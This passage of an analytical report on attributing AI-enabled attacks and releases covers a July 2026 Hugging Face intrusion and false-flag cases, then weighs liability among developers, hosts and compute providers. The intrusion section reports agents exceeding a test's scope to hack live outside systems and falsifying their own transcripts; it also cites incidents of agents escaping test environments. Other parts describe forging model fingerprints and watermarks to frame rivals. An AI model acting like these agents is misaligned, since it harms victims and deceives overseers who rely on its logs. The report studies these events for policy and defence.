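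Even without AI, automation can remove signs of human routine. The Chinese officers' malware paused at lunchtime, but an automated queue of tasks can keep running. QTFY's scanning system processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024.

AI can also help investigators by sorting logs and comparing malware much faster than people can. This would ease two of the limits that Rid and Buchanan identify, the shortages of skilled analysts and time, but it would not supply missing records. Lohn expects AI to help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, but considers these judgements preliminary.

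In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, which many other hackers also use, so the tools were weak evidence of who was responsible. But the attackers had to send their instructions through Anthropic's servers, which gave the company records that investigators would not normally have. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and attributed it to the group with "high confidence".

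Anthropic did not publish its evidence for this attribution or the technical traces that would have let others check it, and some security researchers criticised this. Its distillation accusations of February 2026 had the same strength and weakness.

If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no records. Investigators might still have recognised the model's style in the code, but anyone who had downloaded the model could have used it to produce that code. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the intruders were AI agents, so investigators also had to ask whether any person had intended the attack.

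### What carries over to AI projects and releases

Like a long espionage campaign, a large AI project lasts for months and involves many people who send messages, make payments and have online profiles. An intelligence agency could combine such evidence, as investigators did in Moonlight Maze. Hartley's method of finding a person first can also work. Anthropic used a similar method when it matched request metadata to the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

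Investigators have less evidence after a release. They could recognise APT1 partly because it used the same servers and methods against one victim after another. Somebody who leaks a model's weights may do it only once, so there may be no earlier leak to compare it with. Exposing the leaker also achieves less, because it does not bring back the weights, whereas a report on a hacking group lets defenders block the group's servers.

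Cyber investigators usually know that the act was forbidden, because the intruders had no permission to be in the network. An AI training run may be legal, so a government would have to find out what the project is for as well as whose it is.

A government that wanted to stop a training run like Orchid's would also have less time, only 60 days. QTFY was still active after eight years, so an accusation in 2026 could disrupt its future attacks.

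## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The public learned who was responsible for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, eight days after it ended, much sooner than in the QTFY case. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible and disclosed it; investigators had not tracked down the culprit.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in by an autonomous system of AI agents. A malicious dataset let the agents run commands on one of the company's machines. They then collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

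Hugging Face used its own AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It worked out the order of events, which credentials the agents had touched, and which of their actions were decoys. It did not know who had run the agents or which model they used, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

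Both of Hugging Face's guesses were wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and the other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards for a test of hacking skills. Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender has a complete list of possible attackers, but a list based on Hugging Face's two guesses would have left out the actual attacker.

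Analysing the agents' style would probably not have helped much. Tests that identify a model from its outputs need samples from that model for comparison, and OpenAI had never given outsiders access to the prototype. Investigators might have recognised GPT-5.6 Sol, but because OpenAI released that model to the public the same month, they might then have suspected one of OpenAI's customers.

### Trails that led to bystanders

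The agents worked through other people's accounts. They found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. They also found one user's credentials for a storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", in an archive of leaked text, and used that account to store stolen credentials and attack files. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes their "attack launchpad", an unsecured program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. The agents also passed data through public paste sites and a screenshot service.

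The agents also used Hugging Face's own site to control its hijacked machines. A program they had installed on the machines checked a public dataset on the site for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the machines never contacted the agents directly.

An investigator who followed these trails would have reached Modal's customer, the owner of the storage account and some Hugging Face users. All of them were innocent, like the 84-year-old woman in Arkansas in Lin's example. The leaked credentials were little help in identifying the culprit, because anyone could have found them.

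The agents' targets were ambiguous too. They took files from a hacking benchmark, which in hindsight suggests that someone was testing a model. But they also took source code and the keys to Hugging Face's internal messaging system, which a spy or a thief would want. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Forlini that the agents had only simulated every destructive cloud command they issued, though a careful spy might do that too.

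Nobody claimed responsibility for the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff had started the test, but no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so there was no human motive to discover.

Even the agents' motive was hard to establish. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Outside researchers who read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues more generally that a harmful act does not prove a model had harmful aims, because researchers who investigate such acts have mostly found benign explanations.

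### The suspects on 17 July

The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, a reasonable investigator would have had at least six kinds of suspect.

| Suspect | Why it was plausible | Why it was doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers | A Chinese state-sponsored group had run a largely automated campaign with Claude in 2025 | People had directed that campaign, whereas these agents seemed to act alone |
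| Criminals | They could sell stolen passwords or demand a ransom | No ransom demand was known |
| A security researcher or testing firm | The agents seemed to run on software made for security research | Researchers normally get permission first |
| An individual with an open-weight model | Such models are free and have no usage controls | Running so many agents would be expensive |
| The owner of an account the agents used | The attack passed through it | The credentials had already leaked |
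| An AI company that had lost control of its agents | Agents had escaped from tests before | No known escape had done this much damage |

Earlier incidents made the possibility of escaped agents more credible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had broken out of test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

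Several companies could have been responsible for escaped agents, and some could not have ruled themselves out. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. TechFeed reports that in six of them, Claude models had reached the live systems of three outside organisations. If Hugging Face had asked Anthropic on 17 July whether its agents were responsible, Anthropic would have needed a similar review to answer reliably.

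### What retaliation would have risked

A government determined to respond on 17 July would probably have looked first at the groups it usually suspects. If the United States had blamed Chinese hackers and disrupted their networks, it would have learned four days later that an American company was responsible. By then China might have retaliated, and other countries would have had good reason to doubt the next American accusation. The United States nearly made a similar mistake in the Solar Sunrise case.

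Attacking the machines involved would have been no safer. The system used to launch the intrusion belonged to a Modal customer, and disabling it could have destroyed evidence and the customer's work.

Waiting did little harm. The agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, so retaliation could not have protected the company. Hugging Face could close the security holes, replace its credentials, rebuild the affected machines and report the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and it did all four. It also named nobody, which was right given the evidence it had.

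A threat of retaliation also could not have deterred this attack directly, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to carry it out. At most, the threat could have given the company a reason to supervise its tests more closely.

### How the answer came

The following timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
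| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face again |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

In the conversation on 20 July, OpenAI wanted Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

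Each company had part of the evidence, as in the cases Chocron and colleagues studied. Once OpenAI knew it had something to ask about, the companies put the two parts together in one conversation.

Without the alert on 19 July, OpenAI might easily have gone on believing that it was only a worried customer. The alert came six days after the intrusion had ended, and concerned other activity by agents on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had also investigated related alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but they let the tests continue after the first and resumed them two days after the second.

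### How far to trust an admission

A company might falsely claim responsibility for an attack to advertise how capable its models are. OpenAI's admission is more convincing than a bare claim because it fits evidence that Hugging Face had collected independently, and because it exposed OpenAI to legal action. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in September, and that at a Senate hearing the next day Senator Josh Hawley summed up his view of developers' liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". California has since sued too, and the European Commission may investigate.

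These consequences could make the next company less willing to come forward. Suppose admitting an incident costs a company $100 million, while hiding it costs $400 million if somebody finds out. A company that cares only about money will admit the incident if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. If lawsuits double the cost of admitting it, that threshold rises to 50%. OpenAI had little chance of hiding its role by the evening of 20 July, because Hugging Face had learned of the connection in the same conversation. A company that made the discovery alone would have more choice about whether to disclose it.

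### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face would still have known how the agents got in and what they took. Its best clue to the culprit would have been the name of OpenAI's server. But that name could also have appeared because the intruder had also broken into OpenAI, or because somebody had planted it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially thinks there is a 3% chance that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and that the server's name is 25 times as likely to turn up if they were as if they weren't. Finding the name would then raise the investigator's estimate to only 44%. Someone who started at 10%, perhaps after reading METR's report on the 44 incidents, would reach 74%. That might justify demanding OpenAI's records, but probably not punishing the company.

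Police could also have demanded records from Modal, the storage service and the paste sites. IP addresses in those records might have led to OpenAI, if the services had kept them. This would probably have taken weeks or months. If the agents had belonged to a company in a country that refused to cooperate, police might have identified the hijacked accounts but not the company.

### Records that the agents could change

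Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale, by making the transcript show a different command from the one they had run.

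A log is less reliable as evidence if a suspect can edit it. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs. There is no evidence that the agents falsified those logs, but an investigator should check such records against others that the agents could not reach. The replaced credentials were a good check because Hugging Face had its own record of them. In an October note listed among its *Updates*, METR recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

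### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July METR proposed a standard way to investigate such incidents. The Decoder reports that under the proposal, AI companies would keep systematic records of serious misbehavior by agents. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth.

The investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

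The METR and Redwood study at OpenAI put part of this into practice. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or check OpenAI's own report. They also acknowledge that they made some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Anthropic has since asked METR to investigate its three incidents.

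METR's proposal would help more with explaining an incident than with identifying an unknown culprit, because the investigators start with a company that has already recognised the agents as its own. The systematic records could still help with attribution, because a company that kept them could search them whenever a victim reported an attack by unidentified agents.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on the company's consent. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the company did not release the logs he had requested. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify. After an attack like this one, such a body could order every American developer to search its test records, including developers reluctant to do so. It could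 not give the same order to a foreign laboratory or to someone running an open-weight model on private machines.

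## Framing a rival

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left evidence pointing to innocent people, though nobody had planned it. Culprits sometimes leave such evidence on purpose, for various reasons.

Somebody who plants evidence against a rival wants the rival punished, so the evidence has to be convincing. A culprit who hides behind a usual suspect can escape punishment just by leaving investigators too unsure to punish anyone. A culprit who has already been accused may also claim to have been framed.

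### Whom to imitate

In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker disguise its attacks as someone else's. They prove that, other things being equal, this attacker will most often imitate an actor that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to copy.

An attacker who imitates a rival is least likely to be suspected when the rival launches many attacks of its own. The expected number of genuine attacks traced to the rival is the number it launches, times the chance that the defender detects each one, times the chance that the evidence then points to the rival. The larger this number is, the less likely it is that the imitator carried out any given attack traced to the rival.

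Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each release 20 forbidden models, and the government detects them all. A's models have a reliable fingerprint, so the government traces 18 of them to A. It traces only 10 of B's models to B, and the evidence on the rest doesn't implicate anyone. A third company, C, releases five forbidden models and can disguise them perfectly as A's or B's.

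| C imitates | Cases that look like the target's | Chance that C is responsible | Chance that the target is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 22% | 78% |
| B | 15 | 33% | 67% |

If C only wants to hide, A is the better target, because C attracts less suspicion by framing A than by framing B. A is also the better target if C wants a rival punished, because a government that needs 75% confidence will punish A in all 23 cases, five of them wrongly, but will never punish B. A and B behave the same way, so the difference comes entirely from A's better fingerprint.

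A fingerprint that is hard to forge can still protect A. If C's disguise worked for only one release in five, evidence from the other four might point to C.

If A's model is open-weight, C can frame A without forging any evidence. It can download the model, add a dangerous skill and post the result, and an accurate provenance test will connect the file to A. Investigators should realise that anyone could have done this. A is in more danger of being blamed if its weights are supposed to be private and C has secretly obtained a copy, because A and its licensees may then seem to be the only suspects.

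A disguise becomes less useful the more often C uses it. If C released seven models that looked like A's, the government would be only 72% sure of A's guilt in each case and would stop punishing A. An imitator may therefore spread its attacks over several targets. But if many attackers can imitate one another, they have a reason to choose the same target, because each can hide among the others' imitations. Baliga and colleagues avoid this complication by allowing only one imitator.

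Frequent imitation also helps A deny its own releases. Baliga and colleagues give China as an example. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, an infiltration of government and business networks around the world that originated in China. They reported that the Chinese government could be responsible, but so could another state operating from China to mislead investigators. Baliga and colleagues think worries about false flags are a major reason the United States has been reluctant to retaliate against China.

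A denial should not change investigators' minds by itself, because a guilty government and a framed one would both say they had been framed. Investigators have to judge how common framing is and who else had the means.

### Three deceptions and what exposed them

On 9 February 2018, hackers attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with a program that wiped data. They used North Korean internet addresses, and parts of the program resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Talos, a security research group at Cisco, pointed out that such resemblances can be innocent.

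A more specific clue was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file, listing the tools that built it. The record in the Olympic program was identical to one in a Lazarus program. According to Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, analysts discovered that the record was fake because it listed a version of Microsoft's tools from the 1990s, while the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces. Analysts also found a second copy of the program with a genuine record. The attackers had apparently built this copy less than two hours after the attack and forgotten to fake the record, probably because they were in a hurry. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that Lazarus had protected its earlier malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, while the Olympic hackers used "123".

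Kaspersky's analysts noticed the matching record on 13 February and immediately distrusted it because it seemed "too good to be true". About two weeks after the attack, anonymous US intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). They could not have learned this from the fake record, which showed only that somebody wanted to implicate Lazarus.

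Formal accusations came in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges against six officers and alleged that two of them had written parts of the program used in the Olympic attack. On the same day, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said that the officers' unit was "almost certainly" responsible, which it defined as a probability of at least 95%. It also said that the GRU had posed as Chinese hackers as well as North Korean ones. It is unclear whether the GRU wanted North Korea punished or only wanted to hide its own role.

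In another case, a Russian hacking group known as Turla broke into the systems of an Iranian hacking group and used that group's own tools and servers to attack other victims. Reuters' *Hacking the Hackers* (2019) reports that Turla got into organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months, and that Estonian and Czech authorities had accused it of working for Russia's security service, the FSB.

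An NSA advisory (2019), produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the evidence against Turla. On some victims' machines, a spying tool had been installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers and later used from servers linked to Turla. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for a back door that the Iranians used, which it would not have needed to do if it had installed the back doors itself.

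The first public signs of the takeover appeared in June 2019, in the security company Symantec's report *Waterbug*. In January 2018, a password-stealing program had reached a victim in the Middle East from the Iranian group's server, but it was packaged in a way that Symantec had seen only in Turla's malware. The report came out about 17 months after that attack, and the British and American governments confirmed the takeover four months later. In late 2017 and early 2018, the NCSC had already warned that Turla was using two of the tools, but only later analysis showed that they were very likely Iranian.

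Turla may not have been trying to blame Iran. Paul Chichester of the NCSC told Reuters that the group wanted to pose as an attacker its victims would expect. Symantec was less sure that Turla was posing as anyone, because it had also used its own servers against the same victim, which would have been careless in a false-flag operation. Turla may simply have wanted the access that the Iranians already had. British officials knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran as a result. The Russian government called the press reports an "unsavory interpretation" of the advisory, according to Reuters' *Moscow Dismisses Russian Reports Group Hijacked Iranian Spying Operation* (2019).

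The third deception blamed an invented culprit. In June 2016 the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had broken into the computers of the US Democratic National Committee. Within 24 hours, according to Computer Weekly, the GRU began making the hack look like the work of a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* says that on 15 June the officers used a server in Moscow to search for English phrases, which then appeared in Guccifer's first blog post.

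Baliga and colleagues say that in this case investigators first blamed the Romanian and later the Russians. But prosecutors say the officers invented the Romanian only after people had publicly accused Russia, so he was meant to draw suspicion away from an existing suspect.

The indictment came in July 2018, two years after the deception began. SecurityWeek finds eight kinds of mistakes by the officers in it, including reused accounts and computers, a recognisable writing style and traceable payments. For example, the same bitcoin-mining operation paid for servers used to steal passwords and for registering the website that published the stolen documents. These remain allegations because the officers have not stood trial.

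### Forged evidence about AI models

An AI model can implicate the wrong developer without anyone intending it. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when researchers probed their identity. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. A likely reason is that their training data contained many conversations with well-known chatbots. So the developers most likely to be wrongly named are also the ones investigators would probably suspect first.

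Even if OpenAI's models always named OpenAI as their developer, judging by these figures they would be at most about eight times as likely to name OpenAI as another developer's models. With 12 equally likely suspects, investigators who relied on the name alone could be at most about 43% sure that the model was OpenAI's. The name is even weaker evidence if somebody may have fine-tuned the model to give it.

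Users once suspected that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, was a rebranded ChatGPT, because its answers seemed to name OpenAI as its developer and included a link to OpenAI's site. iFlytek replied that the two companies had used similar training data. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, studied 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. Those models answered other questions quite differently from the models they claimed to be, so Li and colleagues concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying. This is good evidence against rebranding, but a model partly trained on ChatGPT's answers might also misidentify itself and still answer other questions differently from ChatGPT.

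An accuser can also make a false claim deliberately. In many tests of model ownership, as with the planted marks described earlier, the owner registers a list of unusual inputs and the answers its model gives, and a judge checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can prepare a list on which many unrelated models will match. This works even if the judge requires proof that the accuser registered the list before the suspect model existed.

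Liu and colleagues tried false claims against six published tests. They accused image classifiers that they had trained independently and Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. The claims succeeded against all six tests with a realistic threshold for a match, and against five with the threshold least favourable to the accuser. On one test, Rekognition matched 68% of the accuser's answers, above the realistic threshold of 42%. *FIT-Print* (2025) later found the same weakness in three other fingerprinting methods and proposed one that resists false claims.

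The simplest remedy is for the judge to choose the inputs. If the accuser has to supply them, the judge can first try them on models known to be independent, and reject the claim if those models look stolen too. Nikolić and colleagues' provenance test uses control models in a similar way. But an accuser who could query the judge's models might prepare a list that avoided matching them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. Training a model to resist such lists also helps, but it made one of their classifiers slightly less accurate and can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

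*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers an accuser who steals a relative of somebody's model, such as its grandparent, and presents it as the parent. Its method lets an examiner see both models and relies on hosts to keep records the accuser can't change. These precautions would also help after a dangerous release. The examiner, not one of the suspect's competitors, should choose the test and get the comparison models from their original source.

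Other kinds of evidence can be forged too. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, show that a provider can tune a weak model to pass as a stronger one in query-based tests, though an auditor with enough resources could still tell them apart. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes how somebody could produce malware or misinformation elsewhere, add a company's text watermark and blame the company. It proposes using several secret watermarking keys instead of one as a defence. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) warns that such forgeries are especially serious when people use watermarks to assign responsibility.

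As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of somebody framing an AI developer, although accusations of copying are common. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September the Chinese robotics company JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling JoyIn's AI systems and imitating its website's design to launch GPT-6 Astra. Framing requires somebody to fabricate or plant evidence, so a mistaken or self-interested accusation alone does not qualify.

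### Renting chips in a rival's name

Orchid, the invented developer that hid behind the front company Lantern, could also have given Lantern false papers naming a competitor as its owner. The GRU officers in the Guccifer case allegedly used false identities when they obtained computers around the world, and prosecutors charged them with misusing the identification of eight real people. There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone renting chips for AI training in a rival's name.

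Such a frame-up would be hard to sustain for a large training run. Orchid would have to pay about $29 million, and the competitor could show investigators that the money had not come from its accounts. The data-centre operator could also expose the fraud by calling the competitor's head office on a number other than the one in Lantern's application.

A small job would get much less scrutiny. Removing a model's safety training can cost less than $200, and a cloud provider is unlikely to investigate a customer who spends so little. If the job was the last step before a dangerous release, the false name on the account could become an important clue.

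### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, nuclear strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two powers into fighting each other while staying out of the conflict itself. For example, a smaller nuclear state might secretly fire a missile at an American city and expect the United States to blame the Soviet Union.

A cyberattack could have the same effect. Axios warned that wrongly blaming North Korea for the Olympic attack could have led the United States to sanctions or war. A third party might also start a war by accident, as in Baliga and his co-authors' story of the stolen fighter-jet plans.

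Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could make it easier to frame a rival, because each power would expect the other to sabotage its AI projects. Suppose a third state wanted to slow down both leaders in a race to AGI. It could damage an American data centre with tools stolen from Chinese hackers, much as the Russian hacking group Turla used tools stolen from Iranian hackers. The United States would already have reason to suspect China. More states and groups could attempt this as the necessary skills spread.

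One reply is that a deception is hard to sustain over a long operation. If each step carries an independent 2% risk of a revealing mistake, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 5 steps, 64% over 50 and 98% over 200. The Olympic hackers forgot to fake one file, and the officers behind Guccifer made many kinds of mistakes. A security specialist quoted by Computer Weekly saw the Turla case as proof that analysts can see through false flags, since three private companies had discussed the problem before the governments did.

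This reply is stronger for projects than for releases. Someone framing a rival for a training run would have to keep up the disguise for months, through payments, contracts and messages, while posting a file may take only a few steps. Known cases also make deception look harder than it is, because a successful false flag would be recorded as an ordinary attack by the party that was framed.

A deception meant to start a war also needs to last only until the victim retaliates. NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* quotes Chichester on hackers who mask their identity: "Our capabilities will ultimately identify them." Officially exposing Turla took 21 months, but Kaspersky's analysts doubted the evidence against North Korea four days after the Olympic attack. Even a short delay before retaliation could therefore prevent a serious mistake, although a government might refuse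 to wait if it believed its rival was about to finish a dangerous model.

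## Choosing among developer, fine-tuner, host and compute provider

Even when investigators know what everybody did, a government has to decide whom to punish. Suppose Company A releases a model openly. A fine-tuner rents chips from a cloud company, trains the model to attack electricity grids and uploads the result to a model-sharing site, where thousands of people download it. The fine-tuner added the dangerous skill, but Company A built the model, the cloud company supplied the chips and the site distributed the file.

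A government can choose among the developer, fine-tuner, host and compute provider by asking who caused the danger, who could have prevented it most easily, whom investigators can find, and who would respond to a penalty. Blame depends mainly on the first question, but deterrence depends more on the other three, because punishing the guiltiest party won't deter similar actors who expect to stay hidden or have nothing to lose.

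In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who disappear from defendants who cannot pay, which economists have often treated as one problem. The distinction is useful here because better forensics may find a fine-tuner but will not increase the fine-tuner's ability to pay.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, a party spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause a loss of L. The best level of care minimises

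x + p(x)L.

A party whose assets y are smaller than the harm L it could cause can't lose more than y. If it is indifferent to risk, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)y rather than x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending. It therefore takes too little care.

Whether a firm takes a precaution also depends on the legal rule. Suppose an accident would cost 100, and a precaution costing 20 would cut its probability from 50% to 10%. A small AI firm can pay at most 45, its total assets. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. The precaution reduces its expected payment by only 18, so the firm doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing. The precaution saves the firm its whole expected payment of 22.5, so the firm takes it. If the firm had less than 40, neither rule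 would lead it to take the precaution.

A government could require risky businesses to hold liability insurance, since those with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In an example from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer could never have paid. Shavell finds that compulsory cover tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. The fine-tuner of the grid model would presumably not apply for a policy even if the law required one. Compulsory cover may also shut out people with few assets, including most hobbyists and many academics who fine-tune models.

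### Gatekeepers and employers

If the culprit cannot pay or cannot be found, a government can penalise somebody whose help the culprit needs. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as accountants, who can refuse to approve a dishonest company's accounts. Hosts and compute providers could be gatekeepers for AI.

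Gatekeepers work poorly if a wrongdoer can go to a less careful one. Kraakman's survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) says that their success against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can do this. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) adds that holding gatekeepers liable is justified only if it makes deterrence more cost-effective than punishing only wrongdoers and their companies, which is hard to establish.

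Holding an employer liable for its staff can also reduce how much attribution a government needs. In the earlier example of a marked copy that leaked from a firm where 50 employees had access, investigators could be only 29% sure which employee was responsible. If the firm is liable, they don't have to identify the employee. Kraakman notes that the firm may be able to find and discipline the right employee, and that it can improve its training and screening even if it can't. The firm would still be the wrong target if an outsider had stolen its copy.

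This kind of liability can discourage firms from keeping records. Kraakman summarises an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm may avoid monitoring its staff if what it finds could be used to convict it. An AI company could likewise decide not to log its agents' actions. A government can counter this by penalising companies that fail to monitor, or by reducing the penalty for those that monitor and report the results.

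### One harm and four possible targets

This example uses invented numbers. The grid model will do 100 units of harm unless somebody takes a precaution. The fine-tuner could give up the project, Company A could filter its training data and test the model before release, the host could screen uploads, and the compute provider could question its customers. The government chooses one of the four in advance. It will fine that party 100 if the party skips its precaution and investigators find that party, but it can collect only what the party has.

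| Party | Cost of precaution | Harm prevented | Chance of being found | Able to pay | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | 5 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Base developer | 30 | 80 | 95% | 100 | 95 |
| Host | 8 | 30 | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| Compute provider | 15 | 20 | 40% | 100 | 40 |

The fine-tuner is most to blame and could prevent all the harm for only 5, but goes ahead because the expected penalty is 1. Raising the fine to 1,000 would change nothing, because the fine-tuner could not pay it. Prison might deter the fine-tuner if they dreaded it as much as losing 80, because the expected penalty would then rise to 8. Kraakman reports a similar argument for punishing employees who have too little money for fines to deter them. However, if the chance of being found were 5%, the expected penalty would be 4, and prison would not deter the fine-tuner either.

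Company A, the host and the compute provider would each take precautions if targeted. Targeting Company A prevents 80 units of harm at a cost of 30, a net gain of 50, compared with 22 for the host and 5 for the compute provider. Company A is therefore the best target for deterrence, although the fine-tuner is more to blame.

The host prevents only 30 units because a fine-tuner it turns away can usually upload the model somewhere else. If all the major hosts screened uploads and there were few alternatives, so that screening prevented 90 units, the net gain would be 82 and hosts would become the best target.

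### Base developers and open release

The best argument for penalising base developers is that they alone control a model's original abilities and first safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during the main training run, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Only the base developer can filter the training data, which researchers have found can greatly reduce what models know about biological weapons. In one case, the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. Base developers are also relatively easy to find, because comparing weights usually shows which model a derivative came from.

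But filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues report that one version failed on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also say it is an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computers, which is the ability at issue in the grid model, without also removing the ability to defend them. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Company A might do everything that current research recommends and still be unable to prevent the harm.

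Penalties could also deter useful releases. DeepSeek's open R1 model let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Perrigo reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model during the July 2026 intrusion because a closed model refused to help. That month, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but the benefits they describe are real.

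A developer captures only part of these benefits. In the example, suppose releasing Company A's model is worth 90 to society, including 35 to Company A. Filtering costs 30 and leaves 20 of harm, so releasing the filtered model would give society a net gain of 40. Under strict liability, Company A would pay 30 for filtering and an expected penalty of 19 for the remaining harm, which is more than the 35 it would earn. It would therefore keep the model private, and society would lose the net gain. If filtering protected it from liability, Company A would make a net gain of 5 by releasing the model.

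This favours penalising base developers for skipping precautions rather than for every harmful derivative. Strict liability would also make it easier for a rival to frame Company A. Under a negligence rule, it is difficult to decide which precautions are adequate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the government test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. Such a test could provide a standard, although a model that passed might become dangerous after fine-tuning.

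### Fine-tuners, hosts and compute providers

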